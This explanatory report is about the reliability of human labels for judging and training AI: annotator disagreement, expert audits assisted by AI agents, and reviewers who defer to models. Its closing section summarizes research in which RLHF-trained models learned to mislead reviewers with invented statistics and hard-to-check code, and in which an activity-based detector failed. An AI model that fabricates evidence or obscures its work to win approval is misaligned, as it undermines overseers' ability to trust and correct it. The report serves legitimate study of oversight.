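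No physician graded the same case twice, either, so slips can't be measured directly. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that slips could make up 20–40% of the residual. They base this on an earlier study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline abnormality, and gave the same reading only 53% of the time. Judging a chatbot's reply is a different task, so that range is little more than a guess.

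If developers could predict which cases reviewers would dispute, they could send only those to extra reviewers. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputes from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model of this kind ranked the disputed one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For material like this, a developer probably has to collect several labels per case to find out where reviewers disagree.

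### Disagreement that the answer format creates

Two reviewers can also hold the same view of an item and still label it differently. For example, both might think the comment "Nice going, genius" could be friendly teasing or a real insult, and both might accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as the label. If the form allows only one label, the first reviewer might pick "toxic" to be safe, while the second picks "not toxic" to give the writer the benefit of the doubt.

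Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the one-answer format "forced choice". They propose asking instead for a response set, which is every answer the reviewer considers reasonable. Both reviewers of the "genius" comment would then tick both boxes, and their labels would match.

Forced choice discards information that nobody can recover from the votes. Let T be the share of reviewers who accept only "toxic", let B be the share who accept both answers, and let f be the share of this undecided group who pick "toxic" when they have to choose. If nobody makes a slip, then

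share of "toxic" votes = T + f × B

Suppose 30% of the votes are "toxic". It may be that 30% of reviewers consider the comment plainly toxic and the other 70% consider it plainly harmless (T = 0.3, B = 0). Or every reviewer may accept both answers, with 30% leaning towards "toxic" (T = 0, B = 1, f = 0.3). Both cases produce the same votes and the same majority label, "not toxic". An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), adds reviewers' slips to this model, which further obscure their real views.

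This matters when a developer uses majority labels to choose between automated judges. Take 100 comments, and suppose that most reviewers give the writer the benefit of the doubt when they could accept either label:

| Comments | Labels that reviewers consider reasonable | Majority label | Judge A's choice | Judge B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | only "not toxic" | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
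| 20 | only "toxic" | toxic | toxic | toxic on 10, not toxic on 10 |
| 20 | both | not toxic | toxic | not toxic |

The developer picks Judge B because it matches 90 majority labels and Judge A matches 80, even though B misses half of the plainly toxic comments. B scores higher because of the 20 borderline comments, where A and the reviewers are both uncertain and differ only in which label they choose.

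Suppose the developer had asked for response sets instead, and A accepted both labels on the borderline comments while B accepted only "not toxic". Then A would match the reviewers on all 100 comments and B on 70. If the platform wants a person to look at every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, A would find all 40 and B only 10.

These numbers are invented, but Guerdan and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels led to a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one that response sets would have selected. That is the worst result, not the typical one. (The earlier version reported a loss of 34%, from five models on a single dataset of online comments.)

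A yes-or-no question gives reviewers no way to say that both answers seem reasonable. The developer can easily fix this by adding a "maybe" option and telling reviewers to choose it in that case. Someone must then decide how to act on the results, for instance whether to hide a comment when half of the reviewers accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer or only when nearly all do. Guerdan and colleagues treat that cutoff as a policy decision.

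Response sets are less helpful for questions of fact. A reviewer who doesn't know the maximum dose of a drug may tick both "safe" and "unsafe", although only one can be right for a given patient. The response set then reflects the reviewer's ignorance, and matching it doesn't show that a judge can tell whether a dose is safe. In that case, the developer needs a reviewer who knows the maximum dose.

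### The case against a single ground truth

Other researchers object to giving each item a single reference label. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and argue that majority vote silences minority judgments, particularly about toxicity and safety.

Majority voting can leave a minority group's view out of a dataset. Suppose one person in five belongs to a group that recognizes a certain phrase as a slur, everyone in this group flags it, and nobody else does. The group will have a majority on about 6% of panels of five random reviewers, but on only about 0.4% of panels of 15. Adding reviewers is a good remedy for slips, but here it makes the group's view even less likely to reach the dataset.

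Munir and colleagues cite research in which people flagged hate speech significantly more often when it targeted their own racial group. They also cite work on "jury learning", a method that lets a developer choose which kinds of people should decide a case. Changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of the toxicity verdicts. The choice of reviewers can therefore decide the label, though this result doesn't show which jury was right.

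High agreement can also be misleading. A developer can raise a kappa score by dropping the reviewers who dissent. According to Munir and colleagues, some paid reviewers hide their own opinions and guess what the client wants, because they could lose their pay for a rejected answer. Their labels may then agree because the reviewers have the same employer.

Majority labels can also depend on chance. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out in *STABLEVAL* that when a single vote decides an item's label, removing one reviewer can reverse that label. When the systems under test have similar scores, a few reversals can change their ranking.

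Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument to every kind of label, including physical measurements. They say every ground truth is a human construction, because people decide what to measure, which categories to use and whose judgment to accept. In one of their examples, the creator of a well-known mushroom dataset took the labels from a field guide and counted mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is a sensible precaution for someone picking mushrooms, but the dataset no longer shows which ones were unknown, and researchers have since treated "poisonous" as fact.

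In another example, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then merged the 14 types into five, and a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on whether someone planning a rover landing needs the finer distinctions.

These examples are good reasons to record how people produced a label and not to assume that a dataset suits every purpose, but they don't show that all answers are relative. People chose the categories "edible" and "poisonous", but whether a mushroom is safe to eat doesn't depend on that choice. Högberg and colleagues also rely on facts of this kind. They describe a catalogue of craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if there was an earlier image without it, and they note that some fresh craters were therefore probably mislabelled. That criticism makes sense only if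 a crater's age is independent of its label in the catalogue.

Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that datasets are simply the best available record of natural facts by saying that different choices would have produced a different dataset. That is true, but two datasets can sort the same cases into different categories and each still contain plain mistakes. They also cite disagreement among medical experts as evidence that an expert is not a neutral instrument. This is a good reason not to trust any one expert completely, but if two radiologists disagree about whether a lump is cancer, a biopsy may still prove one of them wrong.

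Disagreement about hate speech can also come from missing information rather than a clash of values. Munir and colleagues mention research in conflict zones where disagreement over hate speech reached 71%, and only discussion among local experts brought out the context that a single label had missed. At least some of those reviewers probably lacked that context.

Part of the objection to majority vote is that it can be inaccurate. "Do the people this phrase refers to find it offensive?" is a question of fact about a population, like the question of what users prefer, and the majority of a mixed panel can easily get it wrong.

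### Testing whether a task has one answer

Chew and colleagues propose a test for telling from the labels themselves whether reviewers are aiming at one answer or several. They tried it on VariErr, a dataset with an unusually careful design. Four reviewers labelled 500 pairs of statements, deciding whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same reviewers judged whether each label and explanation was acceptable, without knowing who had written it.

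If a reviewer rejects their own earlier label in the second round, it was probably a slip, but if they accept it again, they probably meant it, even if the other three reviewers disagree. A typical reviewer rejected about 7% of their own labels.

The test itself looks at who accepts whose labels. It models the log-odds that a checker in the second round accepts a label from the first round:

log-odds of acceptance = average + item + labeller + checker + pairing

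The last term measures whether a particular checker accepts a particular labeller's work more or less often than their separate tendencies would predict. If the task has one shared answer, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are hard for everyone and reviewers otherwise behave alike. If it has several, the variation should come mainly from the labellers and the pairings, because people with the same interpretation will keep accepting each other's labels. Chew and colleagues obtained these variances from 7,710 judgments:

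| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Checker | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of labeller and checker | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues' numbers only weakly support their conclusion that VariErr is closer to a task with several answers. By their own description, such a task should have much more variation from labellers and pairings than from items, but here the items vary about four times as much as the pairings. The variance is largest among the checkers, which means that some people accepted more labels than others. A strict checker and a lenient one may still agree about the best answer. That estimate also rests on only four people. In four of the 16 pairings, the checker and the labeller are the same person, so a tendency to accept one's own reasoning would add to the pairing variance.

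A separate result better supports their conclusion. On ambiguous items, reviewers' labels had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but the odds that reviewers would later reject their own label were about a third lower. They seem to have had a reading of the sentence in mind and stuck to it. However, the comparison is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the reviewers' own labels and judgments.

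The test is still useful, because the right response depends on the result. If most of the variation comes from the items, Chew and colleagues recommend spending money on clearer items and instructions, and scoring models against a single label. If reviewers consistently differ in how they interpret the items, they recommend keeping the separate labels and scoring models against the range of views. Many tasks will contain both unclear items and items that reviewers consistently interpret differently, and a developer may need to treat the two differently.

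Chew and colleagues call a positive result "evidence toward, not a proof of" several valid answers. Two reviewers may accept each other's labels because they use the same bad shortcut, such as assuming that one statement follows from another when the two share many words. Specialists and novices may also form separate camps on a question where the specialists are right. The reviewers' written explanations are a good place for a developer to look for the reason behind stable camps.

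## What happens when the task is beyond the reviewer, and does AI help?

Specialists struggle to review some of the material that AI systems now produce, so asking them won't always settle a question of fact on which they and novices disagree. A "deep research" system, for example, searches the literature and writes a long report with citations, often on a doctoral-level question. One report can contain hundreds of factual claims, and a single claim may depend on several technical papers that the system may have misread.

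### Why a qualified reviewer can still be wrong

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first tried to check such reports themselves. A difficult claim could take them hours because the evidence was scattered across many papers. Small mismatches in expertise also mattered more than they had expected. A doctoral researcher who specialized in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and less reliable on a report about retrieval (letting a model look things up before it answers), and a retrieval specialist had the same trouble with a report about reinforcement learning. Most people would call both of them experts on language models. Someone who had moved to a new topic no longer knew the latest papers on the old one. Professors knew the field more broadly than current students but often noticed fewer fine details.

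A second reviewer from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Reviewers' attention also faded over long sessions.

These are impressions from a pilot, but Huang and colleagues found something similar when they rechecked ExpertQA, a dataset of experts' questions with AI answers that reviewers had graded sentence by sentence. Their AI checker disagreed with the grades on 90 of 200 sentences that had been marked "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect". Fourteen of the 90 contained nothing to check, such as advice to narrow down a question. New experts relabelled 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and they agreed with the checker on 28. One of the disputed grades had accepted the claim that in-memory databases never save data to disk, although many do. However, the new experts could use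 AI tools, so they may have shared some of the checker's errors.

Skill also varies widely between people who do the same job. In many face-recognition systems, software proposes a match and a person approves it. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study that gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and found large differences in ability. The study's lead author, David Dobolyi, says organizations need "a measure of how good a person is at this task", just as they need one for the software.

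### How many planted errors specialists missed

To get such a measure, Huang and colleagues used known-answer checks, which are items with an established answer hidden among the others. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, each with at least one first-author paper in the area. Each student wrote six research questions on familiar topics, received six AI reports in reply, and picked the three they felt most confident about checking. The students earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

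The final test set had 621 claims, of which 143 were known-answer checks. For 120 of these, the researchers had edited a real sentence from a report to introduce an error:

- One edit swapped the findings of two papers, so that each got credit for the other's result.
- Another changed "about one" antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.
- A third turned "among the factors" into "the primary factor".

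The other 23 checks were narrow, true claims, each with a citation that supported it. Planting errors produces a reliable answer key, because the researchers only had to confirm that their edit had made the sentence wrong. When the students later saw how the checks had been made, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

Working alone, the students got 60.8% of the checks right, or 87 of 143, despite reporting high confidence in their labels.

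That looks barely better than tossing a coin, but the mix of checks makes the figure hard to interpret. A reviewer who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading any of them would have scored 120 out of 143, or 84%. The same reviewer would have been useless on ordinary claims, only 27% of which turned out to be unsupported. (Even that rate is probably high for a typical report, because the researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims.)

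The score is more informative about false approvals. At most 23 of the students' 56 mistakes were true claims they rejected, so they approved at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. Their false approval rate was between 28% and 47%. Even the lower figure is high for specialists on topics they had chosen.

The error rate on their ordinary labels may differ from 39%. If all 56 mistakes were false approvals, and natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the same students would be about 87% accurate on a set of claims where 27% are unsupported. If many of the mistakes were rejections of true claims, their accuracy would be much lower. Publishing separate rates for false approvals and false rejections would have shown which case applies.

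### Auditing the labels with a model's evidence

Huang and colleagues then tried a method they call audit-then-score. An AI agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with a written rationale. Where its verdict differs from the current label, an expert compares the agent's rationale with the existing one and changes the label only if the agent's evidence or reasoning is better. The researchers then score the agent against the revised labels. This report calls such a second review of a disputed label adjudication.

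The students went through three such audits, each with a different agent. The first agent was a general-purpose one running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second was the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and then asks detailed questions about each one. The third was DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5, a stronger model. The students knew that the agents made mistakes and that their own earlier labels contained some too, but they didn't know how good the agents were.

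Their accuracy on the checks rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. They overtook the imaginary reviewer who rejects everything only after the second audit, and finished just ten checks ahead. Unlike that reviewer, they were trying to tell true claims from false ones.

The first audit can be followed check by check. The counts here come from the published percentages:

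| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Expert's label after the audit | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 32 | 22.4% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| right | wrong | right | 19 | 13.3% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| right | right | right | 64 | 44.8% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

The expert and the agent disagreed on the 63 checks in the first four rows. The experts' final labels were right on 51 of these, or 81%. If the experts had always deferred to the agent, they would have been right on 40. The agent alone was right on 104 of the 143 checks, or 73%, so the audited labels were more accurate than either the agent's verdicts or the experts' original labels. This is good evidence that the experts were weighing the arguments and not just deferring.

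The audit also made the experts less accurate on the 39 checks that the agent got wrong, from 23 right beforehand to 19 afterward. Like any review limited to disagreements, it could not correct the 16 checks that both the experts and the agent had got wrong.

The last row of the table also affects how the agent would score. Suppose a developer had graded the first agent on these 143 checks, using the experts' labels as ground truth. The agent would have scored 56% against the original labels, matching them on 80 checks, and 81% against the audited labels. Its true accuracy was 73%. The original labels greatly understated the agent's accuracy. The audited labels somewhat overstated it, because the agent had also made most of the mistakes that survived the audit.

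### What the audits cost

The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test set, the first round of labelling accounted for most of it:

| Round | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First labels, no AI | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% |

Together, the three audits added about 50% to the cost of the original labels. The first audit took a little over half as much time per claim as labelling from scratch, and the later two took about 30% as much.

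A developer with less money could have experts audit only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues simulated this on their data by choosing disputes at random. Auditing three-quarters of the disputes in each round would have brought accuracy to 89.5%, and auditing half, to 85.3%. They also tried requiring a second AI agent to approve each change the expert wanted to make. This helped slightly in one round and hurt slightly in the next, so it was probably not worth the trouble.

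### Other explanations for the improvement

The students couldn't have learned from their mistakes on the checks, because the researchers revealed which claims were checks only after the last audit, about a month later.

A more serious problem is that no group reviewed the claims again without AI. By the end, a student might have looked at the same disputed claim four times, and people often catch their own mistakes on a second look. The students also got to know the reports and the literature better, which Huang and colleagues give as one reason the later audits were cheaper. And a reviewer who learned only that somebody disagreed would still know where to look again. The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% combines all of these effects with the effect of the agents' evidence.

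The agents changed from round to round as well, so the later gains could come from better agents, extra time or both. The check-by-check figures cover only the first audit, so they show that the experts added something to a fairly weak agent, but not how much they added to the strongest one.

The checks may also have favored this method. If an error consists of one altered phrase, an agent that finds the original paper can point to the contradiction. Some natural errors are harder to expose, such as a claim that sounds reasonable but that nobody has tested. The other 478 claims had no established answers, so nobody knows how accurate their final labels are. When the students reviewed these claims again a month later, they gave the same labels 92.7% of the time, but they had all the agents' verdicts in front of them and could have repeated earlier mistakes.

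For the same reason, DeepFact-Eval's own score warrants some caution. It reached 83.4% on the final labels with GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. But DeepFact-Eval had been used in two of the three audits, so experts had revised some of those labels in response to its output. Huang and colleagues recognize that a benchmark can drift toward the tendencies of the systems used to challenge it, and they plan a new expert review whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels.

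### AI help for ordinary reviewers

Most reviewers don't have a doctorate in the subject. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested 416 people from Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. The 3,957 items had established answers and included factual questions, reasoning puzzles, choices between chatbot replies, and instructions that a household robot should follow or refuse. The researchers kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening, because reviewers can't improve on a model that is nearly always right. The models were therefore wrong more often than they would be in most everyday use.

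Three people judged each item, and their most common answer became the group's label. Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of items, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. But they often failed on different items. The group was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

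Pairing a model with people was also better than pairing it with a second model. Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same items, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have been right only 74.9% of the time on the items held back for testing. A perfect choice between either model's answers and people's would have been right between 78% and 79% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, with a short reason for each. The reviewer saw them in random order and wasn't told which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The reviewer could edit those answers and had to answer the remaining questions.

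Overall accuracy hardly moved. It was 61.7% with the suggested answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But these averages hide two large changes in opposite directions:

| Kind of help | Items the model got right: without help → with help | Items the model got wrong: without help → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

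The percentages for items the model got right follow from the other published figures. If a is the model's accuracy, then

change in reviewers' accuracy = a × (gain when the model is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when it is wrong)

For the suggested answers, this is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points, which matches the fall from 62.5% to 61.7%. The reviewers had become much less likely to catch Sonnet's mistakes, but a developer who looked only at the small overall fall might conclude that the help was harmless. The household robot task shows why this is a safety concern. Groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the method, although help improved their judgments of safe plans.

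Sonnet's top choice could mislead reviewers even when they didn't know which answer it was. In the choices between chatbot replies, Sonnet's top choice was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. In these cases, reviewers who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 16% of the time. The wrong reply may have appealed to reviewers for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first, or Sonnet's argument for it may have been better.

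In one of these items, a user asked whether music can have bad effects. Two candidate replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether those points resembled what the user had seen in a movie. Three reviewers without help chose that reply, as had the user in the original conversation. Reviewers helped by Sonnet read that the movie question was out of place, and those helped by Gemini read that it was irrelevant. All six reviewers who had help chose the other reply. Nobody in the study could see the earlier conversation, where the movie may have come up.

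Gemini's method was meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself, so the reviewers were mostly approving its work.

All these comparisons between people with and without help are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Small differences in procedure can matter a lot. On one dataset, they at one point had about seven answers per question from people without help and about three from people with it. The larger groups voted more accurately, which was enough to reverse the apparent effect of the help until the researchers noticed and removed the extra answers. Web access could be another difference. The assistants couldn't search, and nobody recorded whether the reviewers did. On a set of factual search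 questions, accuracy was 26 points lower with the suggested answers.

Still, the simplest explanation is that these reviewers were following the model. They did worse when the model was wrong and better when it was right. A difference in ability between the groups would not easily produce this pattern, because weaker reviewers should do worse on all kinds of items.

If help makes people copy the model, they can instead answer without help, and a rule can choose between their answer and the model's afterward. Shi and colleagues tested rules based on how confident the person and the model were. With unaided answers, the best rule beat the model alone by only about one point on the test items, while perfect choices would have added 12 or 13. They also tested such rules across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-model pairing, half with help and half without. Even the best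 rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the person and the model. The rules lacked a reliable sign of when to believe the person.

### Why people go along with a wrong answer

One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Most participants knew little about these subjects. The researchers told them the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

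In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave final answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time.

Half of them had also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before the discussion. This group moved less toward the model's view and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned statistical test found no reliable benefit. The result for the model's wrong answers comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating.

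The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each one, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, spent around 20 minutes researching the question online, and then gave a final judgment. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. The list didn't help. Freelancers who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Specialists later judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

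On average, the online research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Offering some of the freelancers $15 for every correct answer did not prevent this. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that people counted each confirmed statement as support for the conclusion.

Ten more people researched the same questions without any AI and were also right 73% of the time. The researchers did not assign them at random, and ten people is too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that seeing the model's answer improved accuracy. The two best of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answer. Two others scored 50% and 58%.

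People may also defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. The study randomly assigned whether the teacher read that a colleague or an AI system had given the score, and whether the score was too harsh (four correct answers, so a fair grade was 8) or too lenient (one correct answer, so 2). The teachers then gave their own grade.

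When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, and those who believed it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label left teachers 0.30 points further from the fair grade (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points), which is 22% of the average distance with the colleague label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

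So believing that a score came from an AI had a real but modest effect, and only in one direction. It is more striking that the teachers were so far from the fair grade under either label, when they could have worked it out by counting the correct answers. Many probably stayed close to the first number they saw. Others may have had different ideas of what is fair. Several commented that they take a student's illness or family circumstances into account, and a teacher who gives a struggling student 4 instead of 2 for that reason hasn't overlooked an error.

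Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI scores stand because strictness made the AI seem competent. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because they asked for the teachers' opinions of the grader only after the grading, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both the harsh and the lenient cases.

Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the case did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If the AI and the radiologist rely largely on the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

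A general instruction to be more skeptical would therefore have made some of these reviewers worse. But warnings can make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the participants who had been warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with about 82% of the others. Noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than knowing which of its answers are wrong. The people in Recchia and colleagues' studies had also been told that the model could make mistakes.

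### Why help worked in DeepFact and not reliably elsewhere

The results are less contradictory than the headline figures suggest. The first audit in Huang and colleagues' study can be split in the same way as the results from Shi and colleagues:

| | Gain when the model was right | Loss when the model was wrong | Model accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, Huang and colleagues | 31 points | 10 points | 25% |
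| Smaller questions, Shi and colleagues | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 56% |
| Suggested answers, Shi and colleagues | 7.3 points | 16.1 points | 69% |

In all three cases, reviewers with help did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The last column shows how accurate the model must be for help to raise reviewers' average accuracy, assuming the gain and the loss stay the same. It is calculated as the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Even a poor agent would have been useful to the specialists, because they gained so much from correct challenges and lost so little to wrong ones. The ordinary reviewers needed a model that was right more than half or two-thirds of the time, depending on the case.

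No experiment has varied the differences between these studies one at a time, so the reasons for the specialists' advantage are partly inferred. The most likely reason is their knowledge. Someone who has published on a topic can often see that a rationale misrepresents a paper, while someone who knows nothing about Lojban mostly has to judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds. Recchia and colleagues found a hint of this in data from an earlier study with more encouraging results, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, the people who had longer conversations with the chatbot did worse. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the reviewer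 can.

The specialists also had better material. They compared two rationales about one disputed claim and could look up the documents the agent had found. The assistants in the study by Shi and colleagues couldn't search, so their reasons were often just more of the model's opinion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research by Rishub Jain and others, in which reviewers relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. Better material would also explain the benefit of reading arguments for both answers, if that benefit is real.

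The specialists probably also benefited from labelling every claim before they saw an agent's verdict, because they had their own reasons to compare with the agent's. But this can't be enough by itself, because the people in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies also answered before they saw the model's answer, and still followed it when it was wrong. Their first answers were often little more than guesses, so they had no reasoning of their own to defend.

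The remaining differences favored the audits. The specialists had several more chances to look at disputed claims, and most of their checks contained a planted error that a good search could find. Ordinary reviewers might also have improved under those conditions.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations. A developer could take disputed labels with known answers and randomly send each one back with no new information, with the model's evidence but not its verdict, or with both. The first group would show how much a second look helps on its own. The developer should report results separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong, because a single average can hide a loss of the corrections that human review is supposed to provide. Until someone does this, developers who give reviewers AI help would be wise to collect a label before the help as well as after it.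 The earlier label may be less accurate, but the model has not influenced it, which matters more if training has taught the model to win reviewers' approval.

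## Can a model's output persuade reviewers to give wrong labels?

Developers train chatbots to win reviewers' approval, so reviewers' weaknesses can shape the next outputs they judge. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to score well on a reward model built from reviewers' labels.

Suppose the reviewers are short of time and tend to believe answers that quote statistics. They will approve some wrong answers because they quote statistics. The reward model then learns to give higher scores to answers that quote statistics, and training makes the chatbot quote more of them, including invented ones. The next reviewers are just as short of time, and they see many more wrong answers of the kind that fooled the first group.

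A simple formula shows when this is likely:

approval rate = a × T + (1 − a) × F

Here a is the share of outputs that are right, T is the share of right outputs that reviewers approve, and F is the false approval rate. The developer hopes that training will raise approval by raising a. But if the questions are too hard for the model, a barely changes, and approval can rise only if the answers become more convincing. Reviewers are then more likely to approve wrong answers as well as right ones, so F is likely to rise too.

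### The first direct test

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on real people. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, and establishing it usually takes experts with plenty of time. The human reward is the label a reviewer gives under normal time limits. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward, used because asking a person about every answer during training would be too expensive. If the training reward has the same weaknesses as the reviewers, an answer that exploits those weaknesses may also fool people.

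The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python solutions to difficult programming problems. Both tasks had reliable reference labels. Three to five people working without time limits had settled each reading answer, and the programming problems had an average of about 34 tests each.

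They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they didn't have enough human labels to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They based this on a pilot study in which reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

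Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
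|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so a developer who relied on these labels would have seen progress that hadn't happened. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed questions can't explain the rise.

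On the reading questions, reviewers' accuracy was close to chance even before RLHF. In the first row, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Adding reviewers would not have fixed these labels. If three reviewers each have an independent 41% chance of approving a wrong answer, their majority will approve it about 37% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, that rises to about 72%.

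After RLHF, reviewers also approved more of the wrong answers on the reading task with complete confidence, so discarding labels they were unsure about would not have solved the problem either.

The reviewers' comments give some idea of what RLHF had changed. On a question about the effects of moving money toward open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a reviewer agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before RLHF, the model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

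After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but now some passed every test the reviewer wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organized and reviewers could easily find the mistake.

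Reviewers spent at least as long checking outputs after RLHF as before, so laziness doesn't explain the results. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF, which rules out a few gullible people as the source of the effect. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

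A developer who spot-checks outputs may not notice the problem, because the same arguments can fool them too. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own programming model.

### Objections to the test

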